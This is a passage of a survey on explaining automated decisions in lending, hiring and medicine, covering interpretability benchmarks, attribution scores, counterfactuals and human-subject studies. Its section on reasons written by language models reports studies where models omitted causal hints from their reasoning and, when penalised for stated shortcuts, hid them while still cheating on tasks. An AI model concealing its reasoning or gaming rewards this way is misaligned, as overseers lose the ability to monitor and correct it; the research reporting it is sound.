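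Mueller and colleagues combine faithfulness with minimality by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. A method scores well if its small circuits already do what the model does. One of their two scores rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, whether the model behaves well or badly. The second score is more suitable for decisions about people, because an auditor looking for bias also wants to find the parts that make decisions worse.

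The benchmark has four tasks, including two-digit arithmetic and school science questions. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effect of patching each component or learned which components they could switch off. The best method for locating a particular concept searches directly for activations that behave like that concept when altered. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the network's original units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition that used the same benchmark, reports further gains from combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. It also reports better results from methods that allowed for more complicated relations between activations and concepts.

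These results rank the methods but don't show that the best one found the right mechanism. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was a decision about a person. Mueller and colleagues could check circuits against a correct answer only in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this lack of a correct answer the ground-truth problem. They propose that different explanation methods should agree with one another and that each should give consistent results across related cases. They require both because several methods can agree on the same wrong explanation.

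### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score on such tests may not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by looking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accepting either.

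The trained network had two hidden layers of three units each. Many different circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its units computed. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for each in the network. They found perfect matches for both in several places, meaning that altering a step of the algorithm always had the same effect as altering the corresponding units.

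Explanations can differ without competing when they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this possibility by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. The explanations they found compete because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different parts of the model.

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. They also discuss stricter tests and a proposal to require several complementary kinds of evidence. A network with six hidden units isn't much like a language model, but a larger network has far more possible circuits, and nobody can check them all.

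When two different accounts of a network pass every test, how much the difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. A lender that wants to stop its network from penalising people for their postcode can use any account that reliably lets it do so. A court that wants to know whether the network used postcode as a stand-in for race has a problem if the two accounts give different answers. In practice, researchers also test only a sample of inputs, and two mechanisms that give the same results on the sample may give different results for the next applicant.

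### An experiment on job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) altered the internals of language models that were screening job applicants. They took 120 real CVs from information technology, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each model the same CVs with different names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model had to answer whether the employer should interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs about fair hiring.

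With simple prompts the instructions worked, and the differences between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, grew from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With information about Meta in the prompt, commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

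The largest gap across all these tests was about 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they removed that language.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no reasoning that mentioned either. In one example, the model's stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, and one stated reason was that he lacked experience at modern technology companies.

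The researchers then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. They ran each model on invented hiring and credit cases that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. The difference between two averages gives a direction along which the groups differ. Suppose the average white candidate is at 3 along this direction and the average Black candidate at −1. The midpoint is 1. Whenever the model reads a CV, the edit moves the activation to 1 along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In symbols, with v for the activation, u for the direction (of length one) and b for the midpoint:

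v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If an activation is at 2.6, the edit subtracts 1.6. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every layer and to every word or word fragment, for both race and gender. In preliminary attempts they had set the directions to zero instead, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, in a test that compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, but the researchers had derived the edit from cases that didn't mention colleges. The fact that it still reduced this gap is good evidence that the models had inferred race and were using it.

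The edits had some side effects. On a general-knowledge exam, three of the four edited models lost about a point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic hiring test also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but this 13.5-point rise looks too large for that. Raising the rate for white candidates to match the rate for Black candidates would close a 12-point race gap and lift the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add at most another 6. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone.

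Making this edit requires the ability to change a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks edited four open models, but an employer that rents a commercial model usually can't do the same. The researchers also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out the detailed job descriptions that a real recruiter would use. For an employer, the most useful result may be that a test with simplified prompts can miss a bias that appears in ordinary use.

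### A change of priorities

The edit worked although nobody had mapped how these models screen a CV. Large interpretability teams now also put less emphasis on mapping models completely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) found that many basic questions remained unsolved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

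Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. It had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates more on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more manageable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading their outputs a less dependable way to catch bad behaviour.

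In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual units too early. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main job, counting a unit's positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. He thinks that much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture is a single concept that was extended to related ones during training. For example, one unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

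In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) replied that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs, though some of it probably does. If Cammarata is right, that would fit the benchmark result that dictionary features were no better than the original units. But a list of what each unit responds to does not yet explain how thousands of them produce one decision.

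### From mechanism to judgment

Even a complete and correct circuit for the lender's network would not show whether 15 points is the right penalty for a missed payment, because the circuit contains no record of who defaulted. Similarly, in the hiring experiment, Gemma-3 12B accepted many more candidates after the edit, but nobody knows which of them would have done the job well, so we can't tell whether its decisions got better or worse.

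Fairness isn't visible in the activations either. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing decisions on matched CVs before looking for its source inside the models. Their edit makes a model treat matched candidates nearly alike, but real groups of applicants don't have matched CVs, so their outcomes can still differ. The lender's formula, for example, ignores group membership and still approves the two groups at different rates. Someone has to decide whether that difference is acceptable, and people can disagree about that even when they know every weight in the formula.

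A correct mechanistic explanation can also be useless to the person it concerns. A rejected candidate would learn very little from being told that the model's activation for her application was 2.6 along a direction in the twentieth layer. Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations get from an analyst to a recipient, that making information about a model visible doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. Finding out whether the candidate understood would require asking her.

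## Reasons: proofs and machine tests of whether stated reasons match the model

It is worth checking whether the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant are true of its model before asking whether she understands them. Researchers can do this without human subjects, by rerunning the model on altered inputs or by proving what an explanation method can reveal. Stated reasons are mostly attribution scores, counterfactual explanations or prose written by a language model.

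### Compared with whom?

The best-known attribution scores come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part, and a widely used method called SHAP applies his rule to features. It needs a baseline, which is another applicant, or a group of them, to compare with. Starting from the baseline's values, one switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the output. The order of the switches can matter, so a feature's score is its average over all possible orders:

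φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than j. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline.

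The lender's points formula only adds and subtracts, so the order in which features are switched makes no difference. The order would matter if the lender took a further 12 points from anyone with both a missed payment and an income below 45. Suppose we start with someone who has an income of 50, no missed payments and five years at one address, and switch each feature to the applicant's value. If income is switched first, the score falls by 10 points, because there is no missed payment yet to trigger the extra penalty. If income is switched after the missed payment, the score falls by 22, so the average for income is 16. The missed payment lowers the score by 15 or 27 points, an average of 21. The two features therefore share the extra 12 points equally.

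With the original formula, the applicant's attribution scores against four different baselines are as follows.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant (income 50, no missed payments, 5 years) | 80 | −10 | −15 | −4 | −29 |
| Average applicant (income 38, one missed payment, 3 years) | 49 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
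| Borderline pass (income 49, one missed payment, 3 years) | 60 | −9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Borderline pass (income 40, no missed payments, 0 years) | 60 | 0 | −15 | +6 | −9 |

The applicant's file and the formula are the same in every row. When she is compared with the typical approved applicant, her missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. When she is compared with the average applicant, nothing counts against her, because the lender would refuse the average applicant too. The last two rows compare her with people who just pass, but one attributes the whole shortfall to income and the other to the missed payment. All four rows are correct, so whoever picks the baseline can influence which reason comes first.

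American lenders face this choice because they must be able to state specific reasons for refusing credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports that the official interpretation of the rules describes comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark and with all applicants. For the invented lender, the comparison with all applicants would produce no reason. In the paper's simulated credit records, one applicant's main reason depended on the comparison group. This applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The late payments contributed most to the gap when the comparison was with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use contributed most when it was with people who had passed with more similar payment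 histories and who used 27% of their credit on average.

The way a lender stores its data can also change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the set-up, kept the same predicted class and had a large change in their SHAP scores.

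SHAP also requires a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent. One version fills in the baseline's values regardless of the rest of the file. Another averages over the values that usually go with the features already switched. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only if the features are independent. If postcode predicts income, the averaging version can give postcode a score even though the model never uses it. An applicant who saw that score might wrongly accuse the lender of penalising her neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they recommend reporting those assumptions with the scores.

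### An impossibility theorem

An applicant who reads that her income lowered her score by 10 points will probably conclude that earning more would help. She is right under the lender's formula, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion is not guaranteed to hold for more flexible models.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature's function. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the model's output along a line from the baseline to the applicant.

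A second lender could treat missed payments and years at address as before but handle income differently. Each extra thousand would lower the score by 1 point between 40 and 42, and raise it by 1.5 points between 42 and 50. Someone who earns 50 would then score −2 + 12 = 10 points more than someone who earns 40, as under the original formula. With the typical approved applicant as the baseline, every complete and linear method therefore gives the applicant's income an attribution score of −10 at both lenders. She can't tell from that score which lender she is dealing with, even though a rise from 40 to 42 would lower her credit score by 2 points at the second.

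The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones made of a few straight pieces, like the second lender's. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. For any rule that uses an attribution score to judge whether the output rises or falls near the applicant, the worst success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves.

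This is a worst case, and a real network may never behave like the second lender. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one of credit applications) and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution scores had predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. One such local method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the example and fits a simple additive formula to the results.

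Bilodeau and colleagues find that all the methods they tested are right about linear models, such as the invented lender's, and that the slope of the output is a reliable guide to very small changes. For anything else, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. Asking for the score at 41 is enough to reveal the second lender's dip, but harder questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of a model's reactions to small changes in any of ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark, without false alarms. That figure depends on a known limit to how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

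### Methods and tests that disagree

LIME would return the weights in the invented lender's formula, which are 1 for each thousand of income, −15 for each missed payment and 2 for each year at the address. SHAP, with the typical approved applicant as its baseline, gives −10 for income, −15 for missed payments and −4 for years at the address. Income ranks last by size in LIME's list and second in SHAP's. Both results are correct, because LIME measures the effect of one more unit of each input and SHAP divides the difference between two applicants' scores among the inputs.

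Data scientists often run into such differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another counted it as a reason to approve it.

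The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained to predict a risk score for reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly reversed orders. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the reoffending data. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings from two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

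In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Explanations can also be manipulated so that a biased model appears to rely on harmless features.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to disagreement between explanation methods by training the model so that they agree about it. Practitioners would then have fewer conflicts to settle, but the explanations the methods agreed on could still be unhelpful. Sarpong and Commey describe the impossibility theorem as proof that methods must disagree, which isn't quite what it shows. At the second lender, all complete and linear methods agree on −10, and the applicant who takes this as advice to earn a little more still loses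 points. Schuster and Boge therefore seem right to treat agreement between methods as insufficient.

A method's overall rating doesn't establish whether it is the best choice for a particular question. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave exact SHAP 5 out of 5 for identifying the features that influence an output, and LIME only 2. ChatGPT drafted these judgments from the literature, and the researchers revised them. LIME sometimes did better than SHAP in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, because the question was what would happen near the example.

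Tests of which explanation is faithful also conflict. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment or an income below 45. An applicant has both, but the explanation for her refusal names only the missed payment. A sufficiency test keeps the missed payment and gives her a typical approved applicant's values for everything else. The lender still refuses her, so the explanation passes. A comprehensiveness test removes the missed payment and leaves the rest of her file alone. The lender again refuses her because of her income, so the explanation fails. If the lender refused only people with both problems, the explanation would fail the sufficiency test and pass the comprehensiveness test.

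*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either test can also conflict with a third, which checks how well attribution scores predict changes in the output. The paper argues that an explanation can't be faithful until someone has decided what it claims. For example, "your missed payment was enough for a refusal" and "without your missed payment we would have approved you" are different claims. If a lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant needs to know whether the second claim is true, because correcting the record will get her the loan only if it is.

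Shanklin and colleagues use a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo as their case study. It calculates Shapley values with an approved profile as the baseline and gives the largest contributions as the reasons for refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) includes an example in which the age of an applicant's credit history accounts for about 59% of the gap from the baseline and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing reasons this way amounts to adopting one specific test of faithfulness. The rules and purposes of refusal notices justify some of the choices in that test and leave others open.

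### The nearest approval

Counterfactual explanations avoid some of these difficulties because anyone with access to the model can check them with a single run. A 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues made them popular, and the EU's highest court has since hinted that they may be an acceptable form of explanation. Software usually finds them by looking for the smallest change that would reverse the decision:

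Minimise Σ_j |x′_j − x_j| / m_j, subject to Score(x′) ≥ 60

Here x is the applicant's file, x′ is an altered file, and m_j measures how much feature j usually varies. Without m_j, a difference of a thousand in income would add as much distance as a difference of one year at an address.

The recommendation depends on these scales. Suppose incomes among the lender's past customers typically vary by 10 and years at an address by 4. The applicant needs either 9 more in income, a distance of 9/10 = 0.9, or five more years at her address, a distance of 5/4 = 1.25, so the software recommends a higher income. Now suppose another lender uses the same formula, but the typical variation is 6 for both. The distances become 1.5 and about 0.83, so the software recommends staying at the same address for five more years. The applicant's circumstances are the same in both cases, and neither calculation includes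 how hard it would be for her to earn more or to wait.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out this problem and several others. Acting to change one feature can change others too, unlike editing a single number in a file. If the applicant stays at her address for another two years, she gains 4 points, so she needs an income of only 45 by then. Features also matter outside the loan decision. A person might sensibly take a job with better health insurance even though a lender has advised him to stay longer in his current one.

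Advice can also fail because of the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an income that would have been enough in March may not be enough a year later. Wachter and her co-authors proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even after changing its model. A model may also approve people with two to four years in their job but not those with five, so an applicant who was told to stay in a job longer could stay too long and be rejected again. Loan decisions also set an interest rate, and advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may not tell the borrower how to get a cheaper one.

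The principal reasons that American lenders give describe what counted most against an applicant, whether or not she can change it. Measured against the typical approved applicant, the invented lender's applicant was refused mainly for the missed payment, but the most practical counterfactual may concern income. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations chosen because they are easy to act on may conceal that a decision largely depended on something unchangeable, such as race. But principal reasons are less precise than counterfactuals. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

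In either case the lender selects only a few features. To choose the most useful ones, it would need details of the applicant's health, family and plans that she may not want to share with a bank. It could also choose for its own benefit, for example by explaining how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Offering many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would give the applicant more control but would gradually reveal the model. If the invented lender's tool displayed scores, anyone who guessed that the formula was a simple sum could work it out from the applicant's own score and three well-chosen queries.

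### Grounds for contesting a decision

All this assumes that the applicant wants to do better next time, but she may instead think that the lender got it wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes of explanation. Justification concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all, and rests on evidence about reliability, fairness and legitimacy that experts have to produce. Recourse concerns a person's future decisions, and contestability gives her a basis for demanding that someone revoke a past decision. Huang and Grote consider information sufficient for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove the error.

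Recourse and contestability usually require different counterfactuals. Recourse calls for counterfactuals about things a person can change, while a discrimination complaint mostly calls for ones about things she can't, such as race or age. The lender's interests also differ more from the applicant's when she contests a decision than when she seeks recourse, because a lender that has made a mistake may prefer her not to find it.

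Of the several kinds of faulty decision Huang and Grote consider, counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. If a rejected candidate learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, he has strong grounds for a complaint, even if some smaller change to his file would also have worked. But someone has to test the right change. A model might reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man with the same CV, and accept a white man. Changing only the Black woman's race or only her gender would not reveal the discrimination. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

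Other cases require knowledge that the model's user may not have. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers' software rejected after personality tests. The counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview supports his case only if he can show that his illness lowered the result and didn't affect his work. They also imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model flags as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The model has learned, reasonably, that vegans often lack iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A counterfactual about diet would help only a patient who knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply.

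Counterfactuals are least suitable for finding errors in the data. Suppose the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake and should have approved the loan applicant. The lender could write to her that an income of 49 would have been enough. This would be accurate about the model, but she could follow the advice for years without learning of the mistake. She would notice it if the letter happened to mention the missed payment. Huang and Grote's simpler remedy is to show people the data and ask whether it is right.

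For the rest, they propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. The applicant could ask what would have happened without the missed payment, or with a different postcode, and the lender could no longer select only the answers that suited it. This resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to run the model repeatedly with a definite question in mind. Limiting queries would protect the model and the private data behind it, but would also make faults easier to miss. People may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers with legal and statistical expertise help them.

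They acknowledge that this would be expensive and could help people who are already well off game the system. They leave open how much cost is acceptable. They present the proposal as one way to preserve people's ability to act for themselves, which they think would suffer if society followed Taylor's recommendation to judge models only by their results.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent letter explaining any decision, whether its own or another system's. It produces the explanation as it produces any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons match what determined the decision.

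Researchers can test this by planting a reason and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. In the reasoning they wrote before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from assessing loan applications. But in the previous section's experiment with matched CVs, the model's reasoning also never mentioned the race or gender that had changed its decisions.

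Penalising a model for admitting to bad reasons may teach it to hide them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had reported a similar effect at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the plans and often still cheated. Likewise, if a lender trained its system never to mention postcodes, the system might still use them without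 saying so.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a more general argument about language models that explain people's choices. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Accurate predictions show that a model has captured patterns in what people choose, and favourable ratings from readers show that its rationales are plausible. Neither shows that the model has identified what produced the choice, because a system could pass both tests by predicting well and then making up a good story. People in psychological experiments have similarly given convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made, after the experimenter secretly switched the outcome.

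Wang is judging current evidence and does not rule out that language models may one day explain decisions. To show that a model does so, Wang argues, a study should specify what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as which information a person attended to. It should then show that the explanation does better than a rationale written after the fact by a system that knows only the outcome. One way to test this is to withhold or swap the outcome and see whether the explanation still fits.

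The same test would work for a lender's letters. A tester could give the letter-writing model a refused applicant's file and tell it, falsely, that the lender approved her. If it writes an equally convincing letter about her steady income and three years at one address, its letter about the refusal is poor evidence of why the lender refused her. For the points formula, it is safer to calculate the reasons first and use the language model only to word them. The lender can then check every number in the letter against the formula. If the lender uses a neural network instead, the letter can be no more faithful to it than the attribution scores or counterfactuals the lender supplies.

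## Experiments and surveys with people: what explanations change and which ones people want

Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant that she scored 51, needed 60, and lost 15 points for a missed payment. The letter describes the formula accurately, but she may misread it, disbelieve it or not know what to do about it. A loan officer who sees the same figures may be so satisfied with the arithmetic that he doesn't look at her file. Researchers find out what an explanation changes by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups do.

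The table gives the usual tests as they would apply to the lender.

| What the test measures | Task | Sign that the explanation worked |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system | Say what the applicant would score without the missed payment | People answer 66 |
| Catching errors | Review a file that contains someone else's missed payment | The loan officer questions the record |
| Appropriate reliance | Decide 100 applications with the system's advice | The officer follows good advice more often and bad advice less often |
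| Judging fairness | Rate one system that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race and one that doesn't | People rate the first system lower |
| Deciding whether to appeal | Respond to a refusal, which may be sound or mistaken | People with mistaken refusals appeal more often than the rest |

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts people as over-relying when they delegate a decision they shouldn't. Many studies have participants rate how much they trust a system or like an explanation. These ratings are easy to collect, but they can't replace the tests in the table. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which encouraging participants to deliberate reduced over-reliance, although the participants rated the experience less favourably.

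In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished between tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and tests that involve no people, like the machine tests in the previous section. A test with loan officers deciding real applications would provide the best evidence about loan officers, but the lender would be risking its money and would rarely know for certain which decisions were mistakes. Researchers mostly settle for simplified tasks, such as judging invented applications, because they know the right answers and can recruit thousands of volunteers online. However, those volunteers may know nothing about lending and lose little by being wrong.

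### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the lender's formula, was a sum of weighted features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used two features for some people and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

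People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate on average, because the model's predictions were better than people's adjusted versions of them.

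The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, participants first guessed all the prices without the model and then revised their guesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

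Weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| / |prediction − first guess|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Labeling the hidden predictions "model" or "human expert" also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment carefully.

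The fourth experiment supported this idea. As before, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the mistake, but the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers concluded that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

The lender's formula has a similar weakness. Someone with an income of 5 thousand, one missed payment and 25 years at the same address would score 20 + 5 − 15 + 50 = 60 and get the loan. A loan officer busy checking the sum could easily overlook the income. On this evidence, the lender should highlight unusual files, or ask the officer for an opinion before showing him the score. The experiments tested laypeople on one kind of task, so a loan officer might do better. The researchers also found the bathroom problem by reading the formula, so a readable model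 did help people who had time to study it, though not those making one estimate after another.

### Doctors given bad advice

Professionals also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

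Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a faulty model. Their randomised study involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

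Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). Given that interval, explanations could still prevent more than half of the harm. But even with explanations, the biased model left clinicians between 4.9 and 13.2 points less accurate than they were without AI.

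University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. On the whole, these explanations didn't help clinicians. One possible reason is that a highlighted patch shows which part of an image affected the output but not what the model inferred from it, so a clinician who sees a highlight near a real sign of disease may supply a sensible reason for it. The result challenges Baum and colleagues' assumption that a personnel manager would notice the clues in an explanation from a biased hiring system.

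Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with the predictions and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In the one it described as the most rigorous, 118 people who were not medical experts compared different types of explanation, and counterfactual ones did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

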